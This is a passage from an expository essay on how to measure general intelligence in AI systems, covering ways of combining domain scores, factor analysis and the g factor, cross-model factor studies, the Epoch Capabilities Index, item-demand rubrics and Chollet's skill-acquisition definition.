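A total score can hide a complete failure in one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage. This "amnesia" would severely limit the system, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores next to the total. A total can also hide smaller differences. In the results of *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several kinds of thinking, models with similar overall scores have visibly different profiles across seven categories.

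One way to give the zero more weight is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. The arithmetic mean of ten scores is their sum divided by ten, and the geometric mean is the tenth root of their product. GPT-5's scores have an arithmetic mean of 57%, but one of them is zero, so their product and geometric mean are also zero. The geometric mean would still be 0% if GPT-5 had full marks in the other nine domains.

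Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the two means as points on a continuous scale. The general formula for n scores is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where the exponent p sets how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati calculates M(p) for every exponent from −1 to 1 and takes the average, which he presents as a measure of coherence, meaning balanced competence.

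The last column below is Hendrycks and colleagues' hypothetical amnesiac, with full marks in nine domains and a zero in the tenth.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nine full marks and a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 (arithmetic mean) | 27% | 57% | 90% |
| Exponent 0.5 | 15% | 49% | 81% |
| Exponent 0 (geometric mean) or below | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over exponents from −1 to 1 | 7% | 22% | 36% |

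A single zero wipes out the whole lower half of the range, so no system with a zero can reach 50% on Fourati's average.

Fourati's figures are 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The second is slightly higher than in the table, partly because he starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5. He also replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, or floor, to keep the formula from collapsing to zero. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0%. The result depends heavily on the floor chosen. With GPT-5's published scores, a floor of a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, a hundredth gives 39%, and a million-millionth gives 4%. Fourati suggests thinking of the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect, but nobody has measured it.

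The geometric mean is also very sensitive to how abilities are divided into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a single broad ability in its summary of the theory. If we merge the two, GPT-5 scores 4 out of 20 for long-term memory and no longer has a zero in any domain. The arithmetic mean of the nine remaining domains is 61%, compared with 57% for the original ten, while the geometric mean rises from 0% to 54%.

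Splitting domains has the opposite effect. GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning include a zero for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati takes geometric means inside the domains, with his floor in place, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every narrow ability counts equally, and its hearing score falls from 60% to nearly zero. He concludes that even his 24% is optimistic. One could equally conclude that a strict mean needs a principled way to decide what counts as one ability, because almost any system will have a zero somewhere if the evaluator divides its abilities finely enough.

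### What would justify an exponent

Fourati limits the exponent to between −1 and 1 for mostly practical reasons. With an exponent of minus infinity, the total changes only when the weakest domain improves, so it would not reflect most progress. An exponent of 1 can hide severe failures in individual domains. He considers the range between −1 and 1 moderate, and averages over it to avoid picking a single value. But the endpoints are still a choice, and averaging from 0 to 1 instead would double GPT-5's score in the table, from 22% to 44%.

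He also compares the results with outside benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, and the model's 24% is closer to those scores than its arithmetic mean is. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard set of language tasks. This evidence seems weak because, with only two models and two benchmarks, the matches could easily be coincidence. A benchmark's percentages also depend on how hard its designers made the questions, so an easier reasoning test would have favoured a higher exponent.

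A better justification would come from how tasks draw on abilities. If a job consists of separate questions that each need only one domain, and all ten domains come up equally often, the expected share of correct answers is the arithmetic mean of the ten scores. If instead every task has ten stages, one for each domain, and failing any stage fails the task, the chance of success is the product of the ten scores, provided the stages succeed or fail independently. Ranking systems by geometric mean then gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of success. If each task makes equally high demands on every ability, only the weakest ability matters. Zhou and colleagues' ability profiles work somewhat like this last case, since a single shortfall is enough to predict failure.

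On this view, the exponent is a hypothesis about a set of tasks. An evaluator could test it by collecting tasks that need several abilities at once, scoring systems on each ability separately, and finding which exponent best predicts success on those tasks. The best exponent would probably vary with the set of tasks. For example, forgetting everything overnight wouldn't hurt a system's performance on a three-hour exam, but the system could hardly run a laboratory for a month.

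Fourati bases the argument for a stricter mean partly on human psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning. But a correlation between two abilities in people doesn't show that one is impossible without the other. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so a machine can do the mathematics in the battery even if it fails the memory storage tests.

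Hendrycks and colleagues seem undecided about whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. They compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, much as Boring compared it to power, and say that the weakest components limit the engine. That is an argument against adding up the scores, but they add them up anyway. They also describe how strengths make up for weaknesses in practice. Users paste whole codebases into a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) because it can't store them in long-term memory. Developers connect models to search engines because the models recall facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that relying on the context window fails on tasks that build up context over days or weeks. If so, the right exponent is fairly high for short tasks and lower for long ones.

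### Full marks and human levels

In the battery, 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain. Many adults with university degrees would presumably lose points on calculus or on judging rhythms. Scores are also capped. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model can't score higher there, even if it proves new theorems.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, instead rates systems against percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th. The paper rates depth of performance separately from breadth of tasks, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), Morris and colleagues placed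 the leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and found no public system at "Competent AGI".

Under their rule for combining scores, a general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. It can fail at the rest without penalty and gets no credit for exceeding the level on a few, so the rule is neither a minimum nor a mean. If we crudely apply a rule of this kind to the battery and count the domains with at least half marks, GPT-4 passes two out of ten and GPT-5 passes five. A zero for memory storage then counts the same as GPT-5's 4 for vision.

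Morris and colleagues also explicitly assess what a system can do rather than how it does it, so a machine needn't think like a person or be conscious to reach any level. By this standard, a model that remembers a client's preferences by searching its saved notes has done the task. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether the system has the underlying ability, and they discount success that comes from a workaround. This takes them some way towards a structural account, but their evidence is still performance on tasks, and a good enough note-taking system might pass every one of their memory tests. To classify the notes as a workaround, an evaluator would have to look at how the system works or find a task on which the notes fail.

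Aguilera Briones shows how much depends on such commitments by testing one claim against several kinds of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance alone supports it, but *Levels of AGI*, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll battery and definitions based on learning new skills do not. Under economic definitions, the claim can't be settled without evidence that the systems replace workers. He did all the scoring himself, so others might disagree with individual verdicts, but more test results seem unlikely to make these definitions agree.

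In September 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the model scored 99.9% on one prominent benchmark with a specialised test setup and 62.7% with the standard one. Anyone judging whether the model is AGI therefore has to choose a test setup as well as a definition of AGI.

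### No fixed distribution for "human-level"

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" doesn't define anything. People differ by culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard distribution of human tasks, no agreed way to add up human abilities and no fixed allowance of time or equipment. People also aren't general in any formal sense. They have adapted to a narrow range of environments and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

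In Majumdar's framework, a system can count as AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. One requirement, breadth, is that the system reach a set standard on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. The proof that generality is relative applies to any system that performs better on some tasks than on others. If we set the standard between its performance on two such tasks, the system meets the breadth requirement when all the probability is on the task it does better and fails when all the probability is on the other.

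A further theorem shows that a small change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from counting as broad. Suppose that δ, the permitted failure rate, is 5% and that a system fails at one known task. If we move 6% of the probability to that task, taking it proportionally from the others, the system fails at least 6% of the time and no longer qualifies. Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy the property, but the proof doesn't show this, because the shift has to be large enough to use up the system's margin. A very small shift is enough only if the system is already close to the limit. A system that fails on 1% of tasks, for example, still qualifies after any shift of less than four percentage points.

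Majumdar also considers the expected score a system is guaranteed under every possible distribution over tasks. This is its score on its worst task, because the distribution could put all its weight there. If we treat the ten domains as ten tasks, GPT-5's guaranteed score is 0%. Requiring a score to hold for every weighting therefore gives the same result as setting the exponent to minus infinity.

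One can answer this argument by naming the distribution, and Majumdar himself says that a coherent claim must either do so or limit the distributions it covers. Hendrycks and colleagues do name their domains and weights. Majumdar's argument is a stronger objection to the phrase "human-level" than to their arithmetic, and they can still make the more modest claim that GPT-5 scored 57% on this battery with these weights. Comparisons between models can support a broader claim, because GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and so scores at least as high under every distribution over the ten. Its absolute score still depends on the distribution.

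### Generality in place of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. It defines generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, Q, and separates it from two assumptions that often accompany it. "Stability" is the assumption that some fixed set of tasks will stay representative, and "realism" is the assumption that a hidden property, intelligence, produces the performance.

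In their illustration, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence", but the games make incompatible demands and no such quantity serves all three. The third optimises average performance over the three games and succeeds. But Dhar and colleagues stipulate these results, and the third engineer knew about polo from the start. The hard part of a real evaluation is that nobody knows which task will come next.

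They also present data in which models rank differently on ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle scores, but a weaker reason to give up on the concept of intelligence, since an intelligent answer may not be the one people like best.

Dhar and colleagues cite *A Definition of AGI* as an example of the search for a fixed set of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that evaluators may replace the particular tests as better ones appear, but the ten domains and their weights are fixed, so the objection still applies to those. Dhar and colleagues still need Q, because they ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of evaluation, and someone has to decide what the sample should represent. Their measure, expected performance, is also the same kind of quantity as the battery's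 total score, but they have dropped a claim about its cause. They argue that tasks with overlapping demands could produce broad competence without any single underlying trait.

Two models with the same average score can fail in different ways, one on easy tasks and the other only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore also plot a model's success against task difficulty and define a second measure of generality as 1 divided by the spread of the curve. A narrow spread is supposed to indicate a model that succeeds reliably up to some difficulty and fails beyond it. Under the formula as they give it, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of about 0.11, although it can do everything the first can and much more. The curve is informative, but this measure seems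 to give weaker models higher scores.

Their case for testing on many tasks is stronger. They argue that averaging over n tasks, with m examples of each, reduces the error in the estimate roughly in proportion to 1/√(nm). This is right for the noise within tasks, but their derivation also includes a sampling error of order 1/√n from using only n tasks, which extra examples of the same tasks don't reduce. If the ten domains in the battery were a random sample from a larger pool of abilities, GPT-5's 57% would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, however many questions each domain contained. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used a theory of human abilities to choose the domains, so how far the total extends beyond the battery depends on how well that theory fits machines.

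## Latent factors and ability profiles

The ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery come from a theory that psychologists built from correlations between test scores. Statistical methods can compress a large table of scores into a few numbers, but it is harder to establish whether those numbers correspond to anything inside a person or a machine. Psychologists have argued about this for more than a century.

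### How factor analysis finds g

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score high on one mental test tend to score high on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Boring later explained this pattern by a "common factor". Suppose a large group of people takes four tests and the scores correlate as in this invented table, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

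| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a small number of latent factors, meaning unobserved quantities, that could account for the correlations. In the simplest version there is only one, and a person's standardised score on test i is

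xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the person's level on the factor, and λᵢ, the test's loading, is how strongly the score depends on g. The term eᵢ covers everything particular to that test, including luck. If the eᵢ terms are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 reproduce the whole table. For example, the tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Four loadings have to match six correlations, so a fit isn't guaranteed.

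A squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for. In the table, this is 81% for vocabulary and 36% for memory, with an average of 57.5% over the four tests. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. This sum, called the first component, accounts for 67% of the variance in the same table. The figure is higher because the first component also includes some of the variance particular to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

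The general factor, g, is a very good summary of how people differ on mental tests. In real tests on people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Factors from independently built test batteries correlate with each other above 0.95, and g predicts school results, job performance and health.

The general factor, g, describes differences within a population. If everyone had the same memory, memory would contribute nothing to the correlations between test scores, however heavily every test relied on it. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, so a factor calculated from models like these can't reflect that ability.

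Serpico and Frixione (2018), in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, distinguish the psychometric g, which is this statistical summary, from a neurocognitive g, a brain mechanism that would explain it. Researchers generally accept the psychometric g, but the neurocognitive g has much weaker support.

### Common cause, bonds and mutualism

The equation for g suggests a single common cause, which Spearman thought of as a kind of mental energy. Later candidates for this cause include processing speed, working memory and a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. Serpico and Frixione report that associations between g and such properties often fail to replicate, and that those that do replicate tend to be weak.

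Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. He imagined the mind as a great many small units, or bonds, with each test drawing on some of them. Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and a test score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds it uses. The vocabulary test uses a random 81% of them, arithmetic 64%, puzzles 49% and memory 36%. Vocabulary and arithmetic share about 5,184 bonds. Dividing that number by √(8,100 × 6,400), or 7,200, gives their correlation, 0.72. The correlations for the other five pairs also match the table. Factor analysis would find the same g with the same loadings, although this imaginary mind has no general ability.

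In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, called mutualism. Abilities start out independent, each with its own limit on growth, but growth in one helps the others grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes an arithmetic lesson easier to follow. In their model, growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus some fraction of the others.

Suppose each of four abilities ends up equal to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of the other three. A person whose four limits are all 10 then reaches 25 on every ability, since 25 = 10 + (25 + 25 + 25)/5. If another person has a limit of 16 on the first ability and 10 on the rest, the higher limit raises all four abilities, the first to 32.5 and the others to 27.5. In a population where the limits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, every pair of abilities has a correlation of two thirds, and factor analysis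 finds one factor with a loading of about 0.82 on each ability.

A correlation table therefore can't show which mechanism produced it, but experiments might. If g is a common cause, coaching someone in vocabulary should raise their vocabulary score and leave other scores unchanged. On Thomson's account, scores should also rise on any other test that uses the strengthened bonds. Mutualism predicts that the benefit will spread gradually, and that correlations will be weak early in life and grow stronger. Real abilities could involve a mixture of the three.

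### Factor studies of language models

Researchers can run the same calculations with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy mathematical rather than cognitive, which seems the right starting point.

The first such study, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, covered 29 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* reports that it found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied a much larger sample and found a dominant general factor. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks seemed mostly to measure acquired knowledge.

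One dominant factor also appears in three newer analyses: *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
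| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Drawn from 39 | Principal components | About 50% |

The table does not establish a trend, because the studies use different methods and the highest figure comes from the smallest set of benchmarks. Krakauer collected data on 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but most models lacked some scores, and only 19 had results on all five core tests. Epoch AI filled gaps in its data with estimates from similar models, which could also affect the result.

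A bigger problem is that models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations between tests whatever they measure. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. After he subtracted this trend, the first component still explained 77% of the variance. General improvement over time therefore inflates the factor but doesn't fully explain it.

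Krakauer also argues that the general factor is declining. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released over the next six months. He attributes the fall to laboratories specialising in different designs and training methods. That may be right, but seven models are very few for estimating the ten correlations among five benchmarks, and he describes his results as provisional. For the period after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared, he had only four models with complete scores on even four benchmarks, too few for a significance test.

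Krakauer's argument about hidden trade-offs is weaker. After removing the general factor, he finds that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, with a mean of −0.24, and concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Removing the factor would produce such a mean by itself. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities of similar variance that sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25, even if they are pure noise. Particular pairs might still be meaningful. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science remain positively correlated, at 0.59, while graduate-level science and school arithmetic correlate at −0.80. But Krakauer's own test found no statistically reliable second component.

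### What a factor across models might be

Model size is the obvious candidate for a common cause. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. Adjusting for release date doesn't remove the effect of size, because a company can release a small model and a large one on the same day.

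Size is an odd common cause, though, because it acts during training. A larger network trained on more text might learn more facts, write better code and do better arithmetic, each through a separate mechanism. Its scores would rise together, but no part of the finished model would correspond to g.

Shared training data could have a similar effect. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a model that has learned more of this text will do better on every benchmark that draws on it. This resembles Thomson's bonds, with passages of text in place of units of the mind. Developers also work to improve on all the benchmarks their customers look at, which has no close parallel in human testing.

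Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models improve on all of them because developers pay for work on each.

Epoch AI looked for differences between models that the general factor did not explain. The second component, which was borderline statistically significant, gave positive weight to tests of using a computer or doing office work unaided, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on software agents, and this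 had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

That is slight evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI says, and it comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI thinks heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. It also suggests trying an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, but outsiders can't tell which benchmarks qualify because they don't know what is in the training data. For a more direct test, developers could train a model further on one ability, the equivalent of coaching a person in vocabulary, and measure what happens to its other abilities.

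In the deep world, progress on today's tests should carry over to tasks nobody has thought to train for. In the contingent world, capabilities may still improve very broadly, but only while developers have the resources to work on each of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension and estimates each model's position on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistical framework. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

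1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model at 150 should score 50%, a model at 160 88%, and a model at 170 98%, so the benchmark no longer separates strong models very well. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 165 and the same steepness, the models at 160 and 170 should score 27% and 73%. As long as some models have taken both tests, the fit can put both benchmarks and all the models on one scale, including models that have no test in common.

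The assumption of one dimension is reasonable for language models. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, which fits Desai and colleagues' finding about labels.

The ranking of close competitors can still depend on which tests are used. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (The Decoder, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 trailed Claude Fable 5 by two points on the full index but tied with it on a version limited to software engineering.

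The distances between models are less secure than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the capability scale and bending the curves to match would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so equal steps on the index are equal only because of the curve its designers chose. This matters for detecting an acceleration in AI progress, one of the uses that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes. A sudden kink in the trend would still show after any smooth stretching of the scale, but a gradual acceleration might not.

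### Rating the demands of each item

Factors and index values come from comparing models with one another. Zhou and colleagues instead start from the content of the questions and rate tasks and systems on common scales.

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the subject must say where Sally will look. This question might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. After checking that a language model's ratings agreed with people's, the researchers used it to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks.

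The remaining two rubrics cover things that make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. One is atypicality, because a model may have memorised the answer to a familiar question. The other is volume, because more steps give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each simple addition right 95% of the time, it will get all ten in a set right only about 60% of the time, though the set needs no more skill at arithmetic than one sum. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

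To get a model's profile, the researchers run it on the questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand on each scale. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%. Unlike a g score, this number doesn't change when somebody adds other models to the sample.

The ability profiles of 15 language models showed separate effects that a single factor would merge. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logic, quantitative reasoning and, less predictably, modelling other minds. Different kinds of development work raised different abilities, which looks more like the contingent world than the deep one.

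Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model, called an assessor, for each language model. The assessor uses a new question's demand ratings to estimate the chance that the language model will answer correctly. It did better than assessors that used the question's text, and its advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the same ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model starts writing it.

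Zhou and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as causal, and a profile suggests experiments that could test this claim. If a model fails a question because the question demands too much logic, it should succeed on a version that demands less logic, but not on one that is easier only on some other scale. But people chose the 18 scales, guided by human psychology, and a language model might fail for reasons that none of the scales describes.

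### Capability without generality

José Hernández-Orallo, one of the designers of the demand scales, and several colleagues had earlier tried to define generality for a single agent, with no population to compare it with. Their 2021 proposal starts from a curve that shows the agent's success rate at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is its capability, Ψ. If H is the average difficulty of the items it solves, weighting all difficulties equally, then

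spread = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)), and generality = 1 / spread

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, an H of 2.5, a spread of 0 and infinite generality. An agent that solves a random half of the items at every difficulty up to 10 also has a capability of 5, but its H is 5, so its spread is 5 and its generality is 0.2. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 is as general as the first agent but much less capable. This measure avoids the flaw in Dhar and colleagues' version, which lowers an agent's generality when it solves harder items.

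The researchers applied the two measures to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality do not always go together, since some very specialised agents were highly capable. The researchers rarely saw generality level off in the more capable groups, contrary to Spearman's hypothesis that g matters less among people of high ability.

How general a person or machine looks depends on how one measures difficulty. If an item counts as difficult when most people fail it, people will tend to look general, because they will succeed mostly on the easier items. A machine that multiplies huge numbers but misreads a simple picture will look erratic. If difficulty were based on the machine's results instead, the machine could look general and people erratic.

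### The dispute over a single scale

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has objected that g is not useful for comparing humans with AI systems. Among people, a high score on a vocabulary test is evidence of arithmetic ability because the two are correlated, but that correlation need not hold when machines are included. In a sample of half people and half pocket calculators, skill at arithmetic and skill at conversation would be negatively correlated.

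Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue more broadly against ranking all intelligent beings on a single scale. Their definition of intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they see no neutral way to weight goals and environments, so they expect equally plausible formulas to give very different overall scores. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman skills with errors few people would make.

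On this view, a bizarre mistake is weaker evidence that an AI lacks general intelligence than critics of AI suppose. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a language model has the other abilities that usually accompany a high score in people. The New Atlantis recounts an earlier, blunter version of this view from the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension.

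One reply is that a concept can be useful without an exact scale. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an article by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who accept that any precise threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary. They argue that people can still recognise clear cases. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, however fast it calculates. This counts against Kelly, but it doesn't really contradict Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who also allow that some systems are far narrower than others.

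Another reply compares intelligence to physical strength. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* notes that arm strength and leg strength are different things, but health, age, hormones and exercise affect both, so it makes sense to call one person stronger than another. This is a good defence of the word "intelligence" against the charge that it must name a single hidden essence. It answers Garfinkel less well. Overall strength is a sensible way to compare people, but a crane can lift a car and can't open a jar, so asking whether it is stronger overall than a person seems pointless.

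Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument implies that a single scale loses more information when abilities correlate more weakly. Among language models, abilities correlate strongly, so a single scale loses fairly little, and the Epoch index is a sensible way to compare models. Nobody has shown that the same scale works for both models and people.

Some claims about superhuman AI don't need a scale. A system that beat people at every ability of interest would rank above them under any weighting of those abilities, as GPT-5 ranked above GPT-4. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a system unlikely, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from a brain.

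Recent models give some support to both sides. In July 2026, as Alberto Romero observed in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on the first two versions of the ARC-AGI reasoning test but 7.8% on the third, where people reliably score above 90%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the third version with the standard test setup. However, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants.

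## Defining intelligence by how fast skill is learned

A human chess champion is almost certainly intelligent, because the champion had to learn the game. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because its engineers supplied much of its chess knowledge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), François Chollet argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like, either by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by supplying unlimited practice, which he calls experience. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it.

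This also explains why critics have long replied that a machine isn't really thinking whenever it masters something that seemed to require intelligence. Chollet partly agrees with them. In his view, the intelligence belonged to the researchers who worked out how to make a computer play chess, and the program is only their product.

### The formula in words and symbols

Chollet separates a system that learns from the program it produces. A method for training networks to play games is an "intelligent system", for example, and a finished network that plays one game is a "skill program". In training, the system responds to situations from the task, gets feedback and updates itself. An evaluation then measures the final program's skill in fresh situations. The system's intelligence is

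I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E) ]

The average covers a chosen scope of tasks, such as everything a person can learn. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the evaluator puts on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system scores lower if it sometimes fails to learn the task.

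The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, and each is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. E, for experience, adds up the relevant new information that each step of training offers the system. G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that a programmer would still have to write, given both the starting system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

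Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (G) with points on a line. The point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". A very short rule that fits both is "true if the number is above 0", but it fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would be longer but would label the new point correctly. If the simplest rule that fits past cases also works on future ones, G is zero and a system gets no credit for the task. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, gives most weight to environments where simple explanations hold.

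### Equal skill after unequal practice

Suppose that the shortest solution to a game is 1,000 bits long. Two learners start with 200 relevant bits each and end up equally skilled. Each practice game provides 40 new, relevant bits. The quick learner absorbs all of them and needs ten games. The slow learner absorbs a tenth of them and needs 100 games, and any information it missed counts as new when it appears again. For both learners, the starting system and the training account for all but 400 bits of the solution. The third system below had the whole solution from the start. All three reach the required skill every time, and ω · θ is 1.

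| | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Difficulty (G) | G / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Ready-made player | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would get the same mark on a test of playing strength. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner is seven times as intelligent as the slow one, and the ready-made player has no intelligence at this game. Built-in knowledge lowers a system's score in two ways, by raising P and by lowering G, though knowledge unrelated to the task has almost no effect.

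Many people will find it odd that an excellent player scores zero. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Chollet wouldn't object much, since he says his definition is useful but not the only one possible.

### A score that depends on the past

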